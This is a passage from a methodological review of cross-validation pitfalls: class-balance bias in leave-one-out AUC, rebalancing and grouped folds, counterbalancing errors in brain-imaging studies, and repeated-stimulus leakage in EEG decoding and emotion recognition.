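The difference, 1/(N − 1), shrinks as the dataset grows, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the difference doesn't matter. With 25 examples of each class, the two averages are 0.490 and 0.510, and predicting them still gives an AUC of 0. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is 0.260, only slightly worse than the 0.250 from predicting one half every time.

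The leave-one-out AUC is biased because it compares scores from different models. Calculating an AUC takes examples of both classes, but each test fold holds only one example, so the analysis has to pool the predictions of all N models before ranking them. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, described the problem earlier and recommended calculating the AUC within each fold and averaging the results, which requires every fold to contain both classes.

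### Which models and scores are affected

Most real classifiers take some account of how common each class was in training. Parker and colleagues show this with Bayes' theorem:

log odds of class 1 = log [f₁(x) / f₂(x)] + log (π₁ / π₂)

Here f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the probability densities of the features x in each class, and π₁ and π₂ are the class proportions in the training set. The first term is the evidence from the features, and the second changes from fold to fold. When the features carry little information about the class, the second term can determine the ranking. In Parker and colleagues' simulations, ten-fold cross-validation on random data could give an AUC below 0.3.

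Austin and colleagues tested three common classifiers on random labels and 20 random features, where a fair evaluation should give an average AUC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients had a mean AUC of 0.23. Random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier both scored 0.48, close to chance. The penalty explains much of the difference, because it pulls predictions towards the training average.

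Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias …*, isolated the effect of the penalty on leave-one-out estimates. Their small example has 20 observations, five of them positive, and one random feature. The training share of positives is 4/19 when a positive is held out and 5/19 otherwise. The leave-one-out AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression, a penalised version. In a larger simulation, they compared each estimate with the model's performance on 100,000 new cases. Leave-one-out underestimated the AUC of ridge regression by as much as 0.274, about four times the error for the unpenalised model in the same setting. Its estimates of the Brier score were nearly unbiased.

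In *Recent paper*, a discussion of Austin and colleagues' work on the forum for the statistical software Stan, one participant replies that the issue has been known for a long time and matters less for smooth measures such as the log score. The participant adds that the error partly cancels when two models are compared on the same data, but this holds only if both models depend on the training average to a similar degree. In diabetes data from 198 people, Geroldinger and colleagues found a leave-one-out AUC of 0.468 for ridge regression and 0.54 for the unpenalised model. Other validation methods gave the two models similar AUCs, so a researcher using leave-one-out would have rejected ridge regression for no good reason.

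The same error affects the choice of settings. Austin and colleagues reanalysed a study that used immune-cell measurements to predict which melanoma patients would have complications from immunotherapy. At some of the strongest regularization penalties they tried, leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.00, while a version that kept the class balance constant gave 0.845. Tuning by leave-one-out would therefore select a weaker penalty. Putting the tuning in an inner loop does not help if the outer loop still leaves out one example at a time.

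### Rebalancing the training set

With two classes, researchers can fix this by dropping one randomly chosen training example of the opposite class each time they hold out an example. With five positives and five negatives, every model then trains on four of each, so the training average is always one half. Austin and colleagues call this rebalanced leave-one-out. On random data, it brought the mean AUC of logistic regression back to about 0.5.

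They also applied rebalancing to 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 examples. The median AUC of penalised logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, but none fell below 0.4 after rebalancing. In four reanalyses of published models, the gains were smaller, from 0.005 for predicting premature birth to 0.021 for one model of chronic fatigue syndrome. The evidence that the new scores are more accurate comes from the random data, where the correct score is 0.5. A higher score on real data doesn't prove this, because the true value is unknown.

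Stratification solves the problem only when it is exact. Austin and colleagues held out five random examples at a time and kept the class proportions as similar as they could across test sets. When 20% of the examples were positive, each test set could contain exactly one positive, and the average AUC was about 0.5. When 10% were positive, some test sets had one positive and others none, and the AUC fell below 0.45.

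Combining rebalancing with stratification discards less training data. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Austin and colleagues give the example of 50 positives and 50 negatives, tested five at a time. Every test set contains at least two of each class, so only the fifth test example requires removing an example of the opposite class from training. Each model then trains on 47 positives and 47 negatives, whereas removing an opposite for all five would leave 45 of each. They also warn against standardising each model's scores afterwards instead of rebalancing. With a nearest-neighbour classifier whose only outputs were 0 and 1, standardising raised the AUC on random data above 0.8 when the classes were very uneven.

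### Groups with a single class

In leave-one-group-out, the shift is larger because a whole group leaves the training set at once. Suppose a dataset of N examples is half positive, and each group has m examples with the same label. The training share of positives then differs by

m / (N − m)

depending on whether the held-out group is positive or negative. In the autism study by Cavallo and colleagues, N was 1,600 movements and m was 40. Holding out an autistic child left a training set that was 48.7% autistic, and holding out a typically developing child left one that was 51.3% autistic. The gap of 2.6 percentage points is about 40 times the gap from leaving out one movement.

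The shift is easy to see in the six-person table from the first section because its groups are so large. Holding out person A, who is ill, leaves 3 ill recordings out of 9, or 33%. Holding out B, who is well, leaves 6 out of 9, or 67%. The shares are 40% and 45% for C and E, who are also ill, and 60% and 55% for D and F, who are well. A model that predicted these shares would rank every ill recording below every well one, giving an AUC of 0.

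Stratification cannot help here, because a person who is ill can't supply any healthy recordings to balance the test set. *Privacy-Preserving Empathy Detection in Video Interactions* (2025) reports this limitation for its own analysis, in which some of the people held out had samples from only one class. Putting several people in each fold makes the classes easier to balance, though not always exactly, as the six-person table showed. Balancing is harder in nested designs, because the inner loop has fewer groups to distribute. Baygin and colleagues list as a weakness of nested grouped cross-validation that a fold may not be able to contain all the classes.

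A researcher can still rebalance the training set. When A's three ill recordings are held out, dropping three well recordings leaves three of each class. When E's single recording is held out, dropping one well recording leaves five of each. This works because the dataset has as many ill recordings as well ones. Suppose instead that it has 30 ill and 60 well recordings, and that ill people contribute ten each and well people two. Dropping as many recordings from the other class as were held out leaves 20 ill and 50 well (29% ill) when an ill person is held out, but 28 ill and 58 well (33% ill) when a well person is. The class balance still depends on who is held out, so the researcher should fix the training proportions in advance and subsample each training set to match them.

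Another option is to hold out one person from each class together and compare their scores only with each other. Both scores then come from the same model, so any shift in its training average affects them equally. Geroldinger and colleagues recommend this design, leave-pair-out cross-validation, for individual examples. But with 50 positives and 50 negatives, it requires training 2,500 models, compared with 100 for leave-one-out. Pairing the children in the autism study would require 400 models instead of 40.

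Neither method works if one group contains all the examples of a class. If every ill patient comes from one hospital, holding out that hospital leaves no ill patients in the training set. Similarly, in some collections of prompts for testing language models, each dataset contains only malicious or only harmless prompts.

The person-by-person label shuffle that Cavallo and colleagues used can also show whether the shift matters for a particular classifier, because holding out a person still moves the training average away from that person's label. If the scores on shuffled data centre well below chance, the real score is probably too low as well. In the autism study, the shuffled scores centred on about 0.5, so the shift did little to lower that classifier's score. Garg (2026), in *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts*, uses ordinary leave-one-out as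 a secondary check on models that predict response to cancer treatment from gut bacteria, and warns readers to consider the class-balance shift when interpreting an AUC below 0.5.

### Counterbalanced experiments

A score can be unfair even when every training set has equal class proportions, because removing a group can unbalance other variables. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an experiment that measures the brain's response to two conditions, A and B, in four runs. The first two runs present A before B, and the last two present B before A. This counterbalancing is a standard way to stop presentation order from biasing a comparison.

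Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the response is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial. The responses to A are then 10, 10, 20 and 20, and those to B are 20, 20, 10 and 10. Both average 15, so a t-test comparing the means correctly finds no difference.

If we hold out the first run and train a classifier on the other three, the training responses are 10, 20 and 20 for A, with a mean of 16.7, and 20, 10 and 10 for B, with a mean of 13.3. The classifier learns to predict A for higher responses. But in the held-out run A came first and has a response of 10, while B has a response of 20, so both predictions are wrong. Both predictions are also wrong when we hold out any other run, so accuracy is 0%. Each training set has three examples of each class, but two of its three runs have the opposite order to the held-out run.

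Adding runs does not remove the error in this noise-free case. In real data, more runs bring the accuracy closer to chance, but they also make the test more sensitive, so the deviation can remain significant. Görgen and colleagues demonstrated it in brain scans of 17 people with six runs each. They assigned two arbitrary conditions to the first and second trials in a counterbalanced way, and found significant below-chance accuracy. It disappeared when each training set contained two runs of each order. (Contrast pairs, in which two versions of a statement have opposite labels, can also push scores below chance, but by a different mechanism.)

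To find such errors, Görgen and colleagues propose the same-analysis check. The researcher replaces the brain data with something whose correct result is known, and runs it through exactly the same folds, classifier and statistical test. For the four-run experiment, the check gives these accuracies:

| Data given to the classifier | Expected | Obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, coded A = 1 and B = 2 | 100% | 100% |
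| Run number | 50% | 50% |
| Trial number within the run | 50% | 0% |
| Reaction times that depend only on trial order | 50% | 0% |
| Random numbers, averaged over many draws | 50% | 50% |

The third row shows that trial order is the problem, and a researcher can discover this before collecting any data. A t-test on the reaction times would not have detected it, for the same reason that a t-test on the brain responses did not.

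The check can also test a proposed solution. Choosing the order at random in each run gives an average accuracy of 50%, but no single experiment scores exactly 50%: accuracy is 0% with probability 3/8, 75% with probability 1/2 and 100% with probability 1/8. Keeping the counterbalanced design and holding out two runs at a time, one of each order, gives exactly 50% every time. It is therefore better to change the folds so that each training set has the balance the experimenter built into the whole dataset.

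Görgen and colleagues also used the check to find an error in the opposite direction. In another analysis of the scans, each run had 12 left-button presses and three right-button presses, which the team reduced to one estimate per button. The estimates from three presses varied more, and a linear classifier could exploit this. When the team replaced the scans with random numbers, 33% of 10,000 datasets gave a significant result instead of the expected 5%. Using equal numbers of presses reduced this to 5.4%.

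### Batches and the size of the gap

Holding out groups can also make a confound harder to detect. In *bioLeak*, a paper on software for finding leakage in biomedical models, Korkmaz (2026) simulated datasets of 500 records whose ordinary features had no relation to the outcome. In one condition, the outcome was more common in some laboratory batches than in others, and Korkmaz added each batch's average outcome as a feature. A permutation test then compared the model's AUC with the AUCs obtained by shuffling the outcomes while keeping the predictions fixed.

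The test was significant in 98% of 50 simulated datasets when the folds kept each person's records together but ignored batches, and in 2% when the folds kept whole batches together. Korkmaz explains that confounding between batch and outcome is hard to detect by permutation when a test fold comes from a single batch. The added feature has the same value throughout a batch, so it can't help the model rank one record in that batch above another. A chance-level score with batches held out therefore shows only that the confound did not help within those batches, and the dataset may still be strongly confounded. Comparing the two designs is more informative than either result alone.

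That contrast measures leakage only if nothing else changes. In a case study of 2,015 tumour samples from 14 ovarian-cancer studies, Korkmaz compared a careful analysis, with an AUC of 0.610, with a deliberately flawed one at 0.810. Only 0.035 of the gap came from replacing held-out studies with a random split. A different method of selecting genes accounted for 0.072, and features that leaked the outcome for 0.093. (These shares depend on the order in which Korkmaz made the changes.)

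Even when a researcher changes only the split, the shift in class balance can widen the gap between random-split and grouped scores. If the features contain no information about the class or the group, a random split with large, exactly stratified folds would give an AUC of about 0.5. Leave-one-group-out with pooled predictions might give 0.3, an apparent bias of 0.2 without any leakage. Scores on labels shuffled group by group can reveal this problem, but adding their full distance below 0.5 to the real score would overcorrect, because the training average affects the ranking less when the real signal is stronger. Rebalancing the training sets and rerunning the comparison is safer.

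## Object recognition from EEG: measuring the bias from repeated images

Paired folds test each trained model twice, once on groups from its training set and once on new groups. A study of object recognition from EEG did this, treating each photograph as a group.

EEG decoding means predicting what someone is seeing, hearing or doing from the electrical activity at their scalp. A single response is very noisy, so experimenters often show the same picture many times. This is harmless if they only want an average response, but a decoder trained on some responses to a picture and tested on others can score well by recognising the picture. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, named this problem and measured it in a widely used dataset from Stanford University.

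### The Stanford recordings

Kaneshiro, Perreau Guimaraes and colleagues (2015), in *A Representational Similarity Analysis of the Dynamics of Object Processing*, showed ten people 72 photographs, twelve from each of six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, fruit and vegetables, and man-made objects. Each person saw each photograph 72 times, which makes 72 × 72 = 5,184 responses per person. A response consists of 32 measurements from each of 124 electrodes, taken over the half second that the photograph was on screen. (The order was random within each block of trials, so the time of a recording did not give away the category.)

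Kaneshiro and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each person using linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates classes with flat boundaries. Under random ten-fold cross-validation, the decoders chose the right category 40.68% of the time, compared with 16.67% for guessing. Their goal was to use the decoders' mistakes to map which categories produce similar brain responses, a method called representational similarity analysis.

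With ten random folds, about 65 of the 72 responses to every photograph are in the training set, and the recordings contain enough information for a decoder to recognise individual photographs. When Kaneshiro and colleagues trained LDA to name the exact photograph, it was right 14.46% of the time, about ten times the 1.39% expected from guessing. Suppose a decoder could do nothing else, and spread its mistakes evenly over the other 71 photographs, 11 of which are in the right category. Its accuracy on the six categories would be

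0.1446 + 0.8554 × 11/71 = 27.7%

This is only an illustration, because features of the category also help a decoder to name the photograph.

### Eighteen papers with the same problem

Kilgallen and colleagues found 19 papers, including the original, that decode object categories from this dataset. Eighteen appear to have trained and tested their decoders on responses to the same photographs. The other gives too little detail to tell, but compares its accuracy with that of an affected paper. (Their abstract gives the number of affected papers as 16, but their text and conclusion give 18.) The same team had counted 13 affected papers in a partly different list of 19 in an earlier search, reported in *Repeated Exemplar Leakage in EEG Category Decoding* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2024).

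Most of the papers used ten-fold cross-validation, with folds assigned at random, stratified by category or not described further. Stratifying by category balances the labels but still spreads the responses to each photograph across the folds. Two papers by the same authors tested on a single response to each photograph, so the decoder could train on all the other responses to it.

The harm probably varied between papers. In two of the 18, the researchers recognised that repeats could bias a decoder, so they used a subset with only twelve responses per photograph and checked the results on other datasets. The original study used accuracy mainly as a step towards its similarity analysis. However, most of the later papers proposed a new decoder and judged it by its accuracy, with reported accuracies on this dataset of up to 54.82%.

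That figure could be fair for a device that only has to recognise these 72 photographs. But the papers present their decoders as recognising kinds of object, and for that claim the target population includes photographs that were not in the decoder's training data.

### Two test sets for one model

To build paired folds, Kilgallen and colleagues divided each person's 5,184 responses into twelve blocks in two different ways.

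In the first division, which is stimulus-grouped, each block contains all 72 responses to each of six photographs, one from each category. In the second, which is stimulus-stratified, each block contains six responses to each of the 72 photographs. Every block in both divisions has 432 responses.

Fold 1 combines the first block of each kind, fold 2 the second, and so on. The two blocks in a fold overlap, because six of the responses to each held-out photograph are also in the stratified block. That is 6 × 6 = 36 responses. The fold therefore has four parts:

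| | 66 responses per photograph outside the stratified block | 6 responses per photograph inside it |
|---|---|---|
| **66 photographs used in training** | training set: 66 × 66 = 4,356 | test on seen photographs: 66 × 6 = 396 |
| **6 held-out photographs** | test on new photographs: 6 × 66 = 396 | discarded: 6 × 6 = 36 |

The 36 discarded responses could have served as tests on new photographs, but dropping them makes the two test sets equal in size. The training set is everything outside both blocks. Anyone who writes their own version should check that both blocks are excluded, because removing only the held-out photographs would leave 66 × 72 = 4,752 training responses, including the 396 meant for testing. Kilgallen and colleagues report 66 training responses per photograph, which is the number left when both blocks are removed.

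Each training set has 726 responses per category and each test set has 66, so the shifts in class balance that distort leave-one-out scores can't occur.

Over the full set of folds, the pairing also bases both average accuracies on the same 4,752 responses, so a photograph that is hard to decode lowers both. For example, a response in the eighth stratified block to a photograph in the third grouped block is used in fold 3 to test a model on a new photograph, and in fold 8 to test a different model on a seen one. Every response is used in both ways except the 12 × 36 = 432 that some fold discards.

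In the 2024 experiment, Kilgallen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the two conditions. Each model had 4,752 training responses, but these came from 72 photographs in one condition and 66 in the other. Testing one model twice, once for each condition, removes this difference in the number of training photographs.

### How much accuracy the repeats added

The team evaluated 14 models on the paired folds, eight from the affected papers and six standard ones. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, for six of the 14.

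| Model | Seen photographs | New photographs | Estimated bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADCNN, a convolutional network with extra weight on electrodes over visual cortex | 51.26 | 43.32 | 7.94 |
| EEGCT-Slim, a transformer with convolutional layers | 50.24 | 42.82 | 7.42 |
| EEGNet, a general-purpose network for EEG | 49.17 | 42.85 | 6.32 |
| STST, a transformer | 45.19 | 40.02 | 5.17 |
| LDA, the original study's method | 39.82 | 35.36 | 4.46 |
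| kNN, which copies the labels of the most similar responses | 25.51 | 24.07 | 1.44 |

All 14 models were less accurate on new photographs. For each model, Kilgallen and colleagues averaged the bias over the folds to get one value per person, then tested whether the mean of the ten values was above zero. It was for every model (p < 0.001), after a correction for running 14 tests. The 95% interval for ADCNN was 3.88 to 12.00 points. (The abstract gives 7.42 as the largest bias among the published models, but ADCNN's was 7.94.)

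These tests treat the people as a sample and the 72 photographs as fixed. They are good evidence that the bias would appear if other people looked at the same photographs, but a different set of photographs could produce a larger or smaller bias.

In Kilgallen and colleagues' results, ADCNN beats LDA by 11.4 points on seen photographs and by 8.0 points on new ones, so it keeps about 70% of its lead once the confound is gone. These results do not support their statement that the later papers' improvements over the original study appear to vanish. The improvements nearly vanish only if we compare the newer models' accuracy on new photographs with the original study's 40.68%, which is itself inflated. The ranking also barely changes, with ADCNN first and kNN last in both conditions and the other models moving by two places at most.

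Repeated photographs don't explain all of the high accuracies in the literature. Even on seen photographs, STST and two other published models scored between 6 and 10 points below the figures in their original papers. Kilgallen and colleagues had to rebuild parts of these models from incomplete code and descriptions, so their versions may have been worse. But they found that most of the papers behind the models they tested had chosen settings using test accuracy. When the test photographs also appear in training, this favours the settings that benefit most from the repeats.

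### Do better decoders have a larger bias?

The table suggests that more accurate models have a larger bias. Kilgallen and colleagues tested this with a regression that also allowed for differences between people and between models:

bias = −6.19 + 0.26 × accuracy on seen photographs

Both quantities are in percentage points, and the 95% interval for the slope is 0.23 to 0.30.

There is a problem with regressing the bias on this accuracy. The bias is the accuracy on seen photographs (S) minus the accuracy on new ones (N), so S is on both sides of the equation. In an ordinary regression, the slope of S − N on S is always

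1 − (slope of N on S)

The slope of 0.26 therefore means that accuracy on new photographs rises by 0.74 points for each point on seen ones. (The text gives 0.76, but its statement that the confound exaggerates improvements by a factor of 1.35 agrees with 0.74.) Chance errors can also create a positive slope. Even if every model had the same true bias, a chance increase in a model's accuracy on seen photographs, S, would also increase its estimated bias.

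The published averages suggest that chance plays little part here. Each average covers 47,520 predictions, so chance in the individual predictions gives it a standard error of only about 0.2 points, while the 14 models' averages have a standard deviation of 6.6 points. A simple regression on these averages gives a slope of 0.25. The slope rises to 0.31 when the predictor is accuracy on new photographs, even though chance errors would now lower it. Among these models, the bias does grow with accuracy.

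Using the line to correct other people's results is riskier. For STST's published accuracy of 54.82%, Kilgallen and colleagues calculate a bias of 8.06 points and a true accuracy of 46.76%. When they trained STST themselves, its accuracy on new photographs was only 40.02%. Such corrections also depend considerably on the method. In their 2024 analysis, Kilgallen and colleagues regressed N directly on S, found a slope of 0.66 and estimated that a published accuracy of 54.28% was inflated by about 12.7 points. The 2025 line gives 7.9 points for the same figure. The 2024 calculation leaves out the intercept, so it assumes that the two accuracies are equal at chance and diverge above it.

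### Some categories gain more from repeats

The bias also differs between categories. Averaged over all models, it was 1.98 points for human faces, 4.55 for animal faces, between 5.8 and 6.5 for both kinds of body and for fruit and vegetables, and 7.65 for man-made objects. The difference between human faces and every other category was significant. (Several differences in the table of comparisons have the wrong sign. Animal bodies minus human faces appears as −3.97, for instance, although the two estimates are 5.94 and 1.98.)

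The original study offers a likely explanation. Kaneshiro and colleagues trained decoders to tell apart the twelve photographs within a category. Accuracy was 18.30% for human faces and 28.87% for man-made objects, compared with 8.33% for guessing. Responses to different faces resemble one another, so a decoder gains less from memorising each face, and what it learns from eleven of them carries over to the twelfth. Man-made objects have less in common, so recognising the individual object helps more.

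This is why bias rises with accuracy across models but falls with accuracy across categories. A more powerful model picks up more of both category features and photograph features, so its bias is larger. A category that is easy to decode has strong shared features, so its bias is smaller. The confounded scores therefore make the hardest categories look easier than they are.

The uneven bias matters for the original study because that study built its similarity map from the decoder's mistakes. When tested on new photographs, LDA confused the two inanimate categories with each other almost as often as it classified them correctly. This result strengthens Kaneshiro and colleagues' conclusion that the two categories form a single cluster. But other distances on the map may have changed by different amounts, so the whole map needs recalculating.

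### Decoding categories that do not exist

Higher accuracy on seen photographs than on new ones suggests that a decoder recognises individual photographs. Pseudocategories test this more directly by giving the decoder meaningless labels. *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2024) introduced the method, and the team combined it with paired folds in 2025.

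They divided the 72 photographs into twelve pseudocategories, each containing one photograph from each of the six real categories, so all twelve had the same mix of faces, bodies and objects. The pseudocategories differ only in which photographs they contain, so training on five photographs from one of them can't help a decoder to place the sixth. The logic is the same as in the autism study by Cavallo and colleagues, who shuffled diagnoses between children but gave all of a child's data the same label.

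The paired-fold algorithm makes as many folds as there are photographs in a category, which is six here. Each fold holds out twelve photographs, one per pseudocategory. It has 60 × 60 = 3,600 training responses and 720 responses in each test set, and it discards the remaining 144.

Chance is 1/12, or 8.33%, though the paper uses 8.25%. ADCNN classified pseudocategories with 19.50% accuracy on seen photographs and 8.49% on new ones. LDA scored 10.90% and 8.79%, and kNN scored 10.23% and 8.41%. No model was significantly above chance on new photographs, but 13 of the 14 were on seen ones. The exception, a network called DeepConvNet, scored 9.92% on seen photographs, so Kilgallen and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write in their introduction that all models could decode the artificial categories. In the 2024 experiment on the same recordings, DeepConvNet had scored 16.65%,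 the highest of six models, which suggests that the later result reflects how the team built or tuned it.

The choice of which photographs to hold out together can push accuracy below chance. Suppose a fold holds out the face from pseudocategory 1 but keeps most of the other faces in training. A decoder that recognises faces will have learned that they belong to other pseudocategories, so its accuracy on the held-out face will fall below chance. Holding out all twelve photographs of one real category at a time avoids this, because it removes exactly one photograph from each pseudocategory and leaves none of that category in training. The 14 accuracies on new photographs average 8.4%, so the 2025 results show no sign of this error.

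Using more photographs does not remove the bias from repeated images. In 2024, Kilgallen and colleagues also tested a second dataset, with five pseudocategories of 23 images each. When the same images appeared in both training and test sets, the six models scored between 22.1% and 30.6%, compared with 20% for chance.

Kilgallen and colleagues illustrate the risk with an imagined experiment on whether people can unconsciously sense the star signs of others. Volunteers look at photographs of faces, and a decoder predicts each pictured person's sign from the volunteers' brain responses. Every face has one sign, so if the same faces appear in both the training and test sets, the decoder can learn the sign of each face and score above chance. The result would look like evidence of extrasensory perception, and the researchers could cite published papers that split their data the same way.

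The pseudocategory scores shouldn't be used to correct the scores on real categories. ADCNN's gap was 11.0 points for pseudocategories and 7.9 for real ones. When the labels are meaningless, a model can do better than guessing only by recognising the photograph, whereas with real labels it would have classified some of those photographs correctly anyway. The two tasks also have different numbers of classes. The test does show that a model can exploit repeated images. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) extends the test to new people and videos.

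### What paired folds can't rule out

The scores on new and seen photographs come from the same model, so training size, diversity and class balance can't explain the gap between them. Differences in difficulty between photographs cancel over all twelve folds, but not within one fold, where the new test set has six photographs and the seen one has 66. If a researcher runs only a few folds, these differences could account for part of the gap.

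The design also can't detect features that different photographs share for reasons unrelated to the category. Kaneshiro and colleagues grouped the 72 photographs by the similarity of the brain responses and found separate clusters for hands, snakes and standing people. If a fold holds out one photograph of a hand, other hands remain in the training set, so the decoder may recognise the held-out hand without having learned anything general about human bodies. Brightness, size or contrast could have the same effect if they differ between categories. Such features raise both scores, so the estimated bias may not include their effect.

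Holding out whole concepts is a stricter test. *What Does the Brain See?* (2026) uses EEG responses to pictures of 1,854 object concepts, with 1,654 for training and the other 200 only for testing. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) argues that researchers should state which unit is meant to be new and keep the test concepts out of training. An ordinary classifier can't choose a class that was missing from training, so the decoder instead has to match brain responses to a numerical description of each image. Kilgallen and colleagues list several datasets of this kind as susceptible to leakage because they repeat images, but a ready-made split by concept prevents this as long as researchers keep to it.

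Tuning is another weakness. Paired folds can't undo the advantage that earlier papers gained by choosing settings on their test data. Kilgallen and colleagues avoided that mistake by tuning on inner folds of the training set, but those folds were stimulus-stratified, so every candidate setting was judged on photographs that the model had trained on. This may have favoured settings that help the model memorise those photographs, as tuning by record appeared to do in the autism study. Stimulus-grouped inner folds might raise the decoders' accuracy on new photographs and narrow the gap. The published bias is an estimate for models tuned in the conventional way, and a decoder designed for new photographs from the start might lose less accuracy on them.

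### Models that predict brain responses

An encoding model predicts the brain's response from features of the stimulus, such as the changing loudness of a piece of music, whereas a decoder does the reverse. If the predictions are accurate for some part of the brain, researchers often conclude that this part tracks those features. Kim (2026), in *Stimulus-Driven Leakage in Naturalistic Neuroimaging*, shows that even meaningless features can give accurate predictions when the same stimuli appear in both the training and test data.

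The usual method is ridge regression. If y is the response over time and the columns of X are the features at various delays, the estimated weights are

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a penalty that shrinks the weights. Researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that predicts best on a validation set. If the features are irrelevant and the validation set contains new music, large weights don't help, so this procedure selects a heavy penalty and the test accuracy stays near zero.

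Now suppose that everyone hears the same music, and the researcher holds out one person at a time. This looks sound, since the held-out person is new and their noise is independent of everyone else's. But the part of the response that the music drives, s, is much the same in the training, validation and test sets, and so are the features. Even random features, U, can be weighted to follow s to some extent by coincidence, and the same coincidence then works in all three sets. The validation set no longer favours a heavy penalty, λ falls towards zero, and the expected test accuracy is proportional to

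sᵀ U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ s

This is the squared length of the part of s that the random features can reproduce, so it can't be negative. If U contains P columns of independent random numbers over T time points, it averages P/T of the squared length of s. With six columns and 100 time points, that is 6%, which without noise corresponds to a correlation of about √0.06, or 0.24. Adding features or delays increases P and makes the leak worse, as it did in Kim's simulations. A stronger brain signal also made the leak worse in those simulations.

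Kim then reanalysed public recordings from people listening to music, deliberately introducing the error, which the original studies had not made. The data included EEG recordings from 48 people. Another 39 people provided functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen in the brain, and continuous ratings of emotion and enjoyment. The real feature was the music's loudness contour, and the meaningless one was a scrambled contour with the same mix of frequencies but random timing. The table shows the highest correlation between predicted and actual responses across electrodes, brain locations or rating scales, with the scrambled results averaged over 100 versions.

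| Data | Real feature, new music | Scrambled feature, new music | Real feature, repeated music | Scrambled feature, repeated music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.085 | 0.056 |
| Functional MRI | 0.118 | 0.008 | 0.159 | 0.069 |
| Ratings | 0.161 | −0.004 | 0.237 | 0.127 |

In the EEG data, the scrambled contour with repeated music scored higher (0.056) than the real contour with new music (0.047). Researchers can't detect the leak from the location of the effect, because the leak is strongest wherever the brain responds strongly to the music. In the MRI data, the scrambled contour appeared to predict activity in the auditory cortex, where they would expect a real effect.

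Researchers sometimes test whether a feature's accuracy is significant by comparing it with the accuracy of scrambled features. Kim warns that this test can miss real effects when stimuli are repeated, because the scrambled features' scores rise too. Comparing a small model with a larger one can instead produce false positives, because an irrelevant extra feature may seem to improve the predictions.

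The solution is to hold out stimuli. Kim suggests fitting a model for each person and testing it on music that was not in that person's training data. If one person's recordings are too noisy, researchers can average everyone's responses to each piece and hold out whole pieces. Before fitting anything, they can also check for repeated stimuli by correlating the responses in different parts of the dataset. In a small simulation, this correlation averaged about 0.8 with repeated stimuli and zero without them.

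The pseudocategory results show that this leak also affects classification. Kim considers classification exempt because a classifier needs repeated examples of every class, but those examples can come from different stimuli. A classifier has to train on several faces to learn what faces have in common, and it can then be tested on other faces. Kim's argument does hold when every stimulus is its own class, as when Kaneshiro and colleagues' decoder identified the exact photograph. A classifier can't identify a photograph that was missing from its training set, so the training and test sets must both include responses to each photograph.

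## Emotion recognition from EEG: holding out people and videos together

Each decoder in the Stanford study learned from one person's data, so holding out photographs was enough to remove the leak. Emotion recognition models usually have to work on new people, so researchers test them by holding people out. But in the standard datasets all participants watch the same film clips, so the model has trained on other people's responses to every clip in the test set.

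In these datasets, the clip determines the label. SEED contains EEG from 15 people who watched 15 clips, and its labels (positive, neutral or negative) follow the content of the clips, as *Investigating the Use of Pretrained Convolutional Neural Network* explains. A clip chosen to be sad counts as negative for every viewer, whatever that viewer felt. FACED, with 123 people, 28 clips and nine emotional states, works the same way. If z is the clip and y the label, then

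y = π(z)

where π is a fixed list that assigns an emotion to each clip. A model that can tell which clip someone is watching therefore gets the emotion for free. Xu and Plataniotis argue that accuracies on SEED, which reach 97.70% in the literature, are an unknown mixture of recognising emotions and recognising clips. They quote a recent survey that ruled out an identity shortcut in this field, because knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they feel. That is true of the person's identity but not of the clip's.

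By contrast, the 32 participants in DEAP, another popular dataset, rated each of 40 music videos themselves, so two people can give the same video opposite labels. In *Sneaky emotions*, Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva (2023) trained a convolutional network to tell positive from negative ratings. Accuracy was essentially at chance when the training set contained nothing from the test people, and it rose steadily as they moved more of those people's data into training. We would expect this if recognising the video accounts for much of the success on SEED, but it isn't proof, because self-reported ratings may also be harder to predict.

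### The person-by-video grid

Suppose a researcher takes one session of SEED, with 15 × 15 = 225 recordings, and sets aside one person and three clips, one for each emotion. This divides the recordings into four regions:

| | 12 training clips | 3 held-out clips |
|---|---|---|
| **14 training people** | A: 168 recordings | B: 42 recordings |
| **1 held-out person** | C: 12 recordings | D: 3 recordings |

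Each way of holding data out uses the regions differently:

| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people out | train | train | test | test |
| Leave videos out | train | test | train | test |
| Joint hold-out | train | discard | discard | test |
| Matched baseline | train | discard | test | discard |

Only region D combines a new person with new clips. The researcher has to discard B, because it contains the held-out clips, and C, because it contains the held-out person. To test every recording once, the researcher pairs each person with each block of three clips and trains 15 × 5 = 75 models instead of 15. SEED also repeats its clips in three sessions, so Xu and Plataniotis kept all three presentations of a clip in the same fold.

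Bendrich, Kumar and Scheme call this design leave-one-person-and-movie-out in *Feature Selection for Continuous within- and Cross-User EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) and consider it the closest to real use. It is still uncommon. For example, *STHMA*, a 2026 paper on a new EEG model, splits FACED by person only and splits a dataset related to SEED by trial, so the same people appear in both the training and test sets.

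### Recognising the video from a new person's EEG

The shortcut works on new people only if different people's brains respond similarly to the same clip. Xu and Plataniotis tested this with three published systems, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST. In each, an encoder turns one second of EEG into a list of numbers, and a small classifier predicts the emotion from those numbers.

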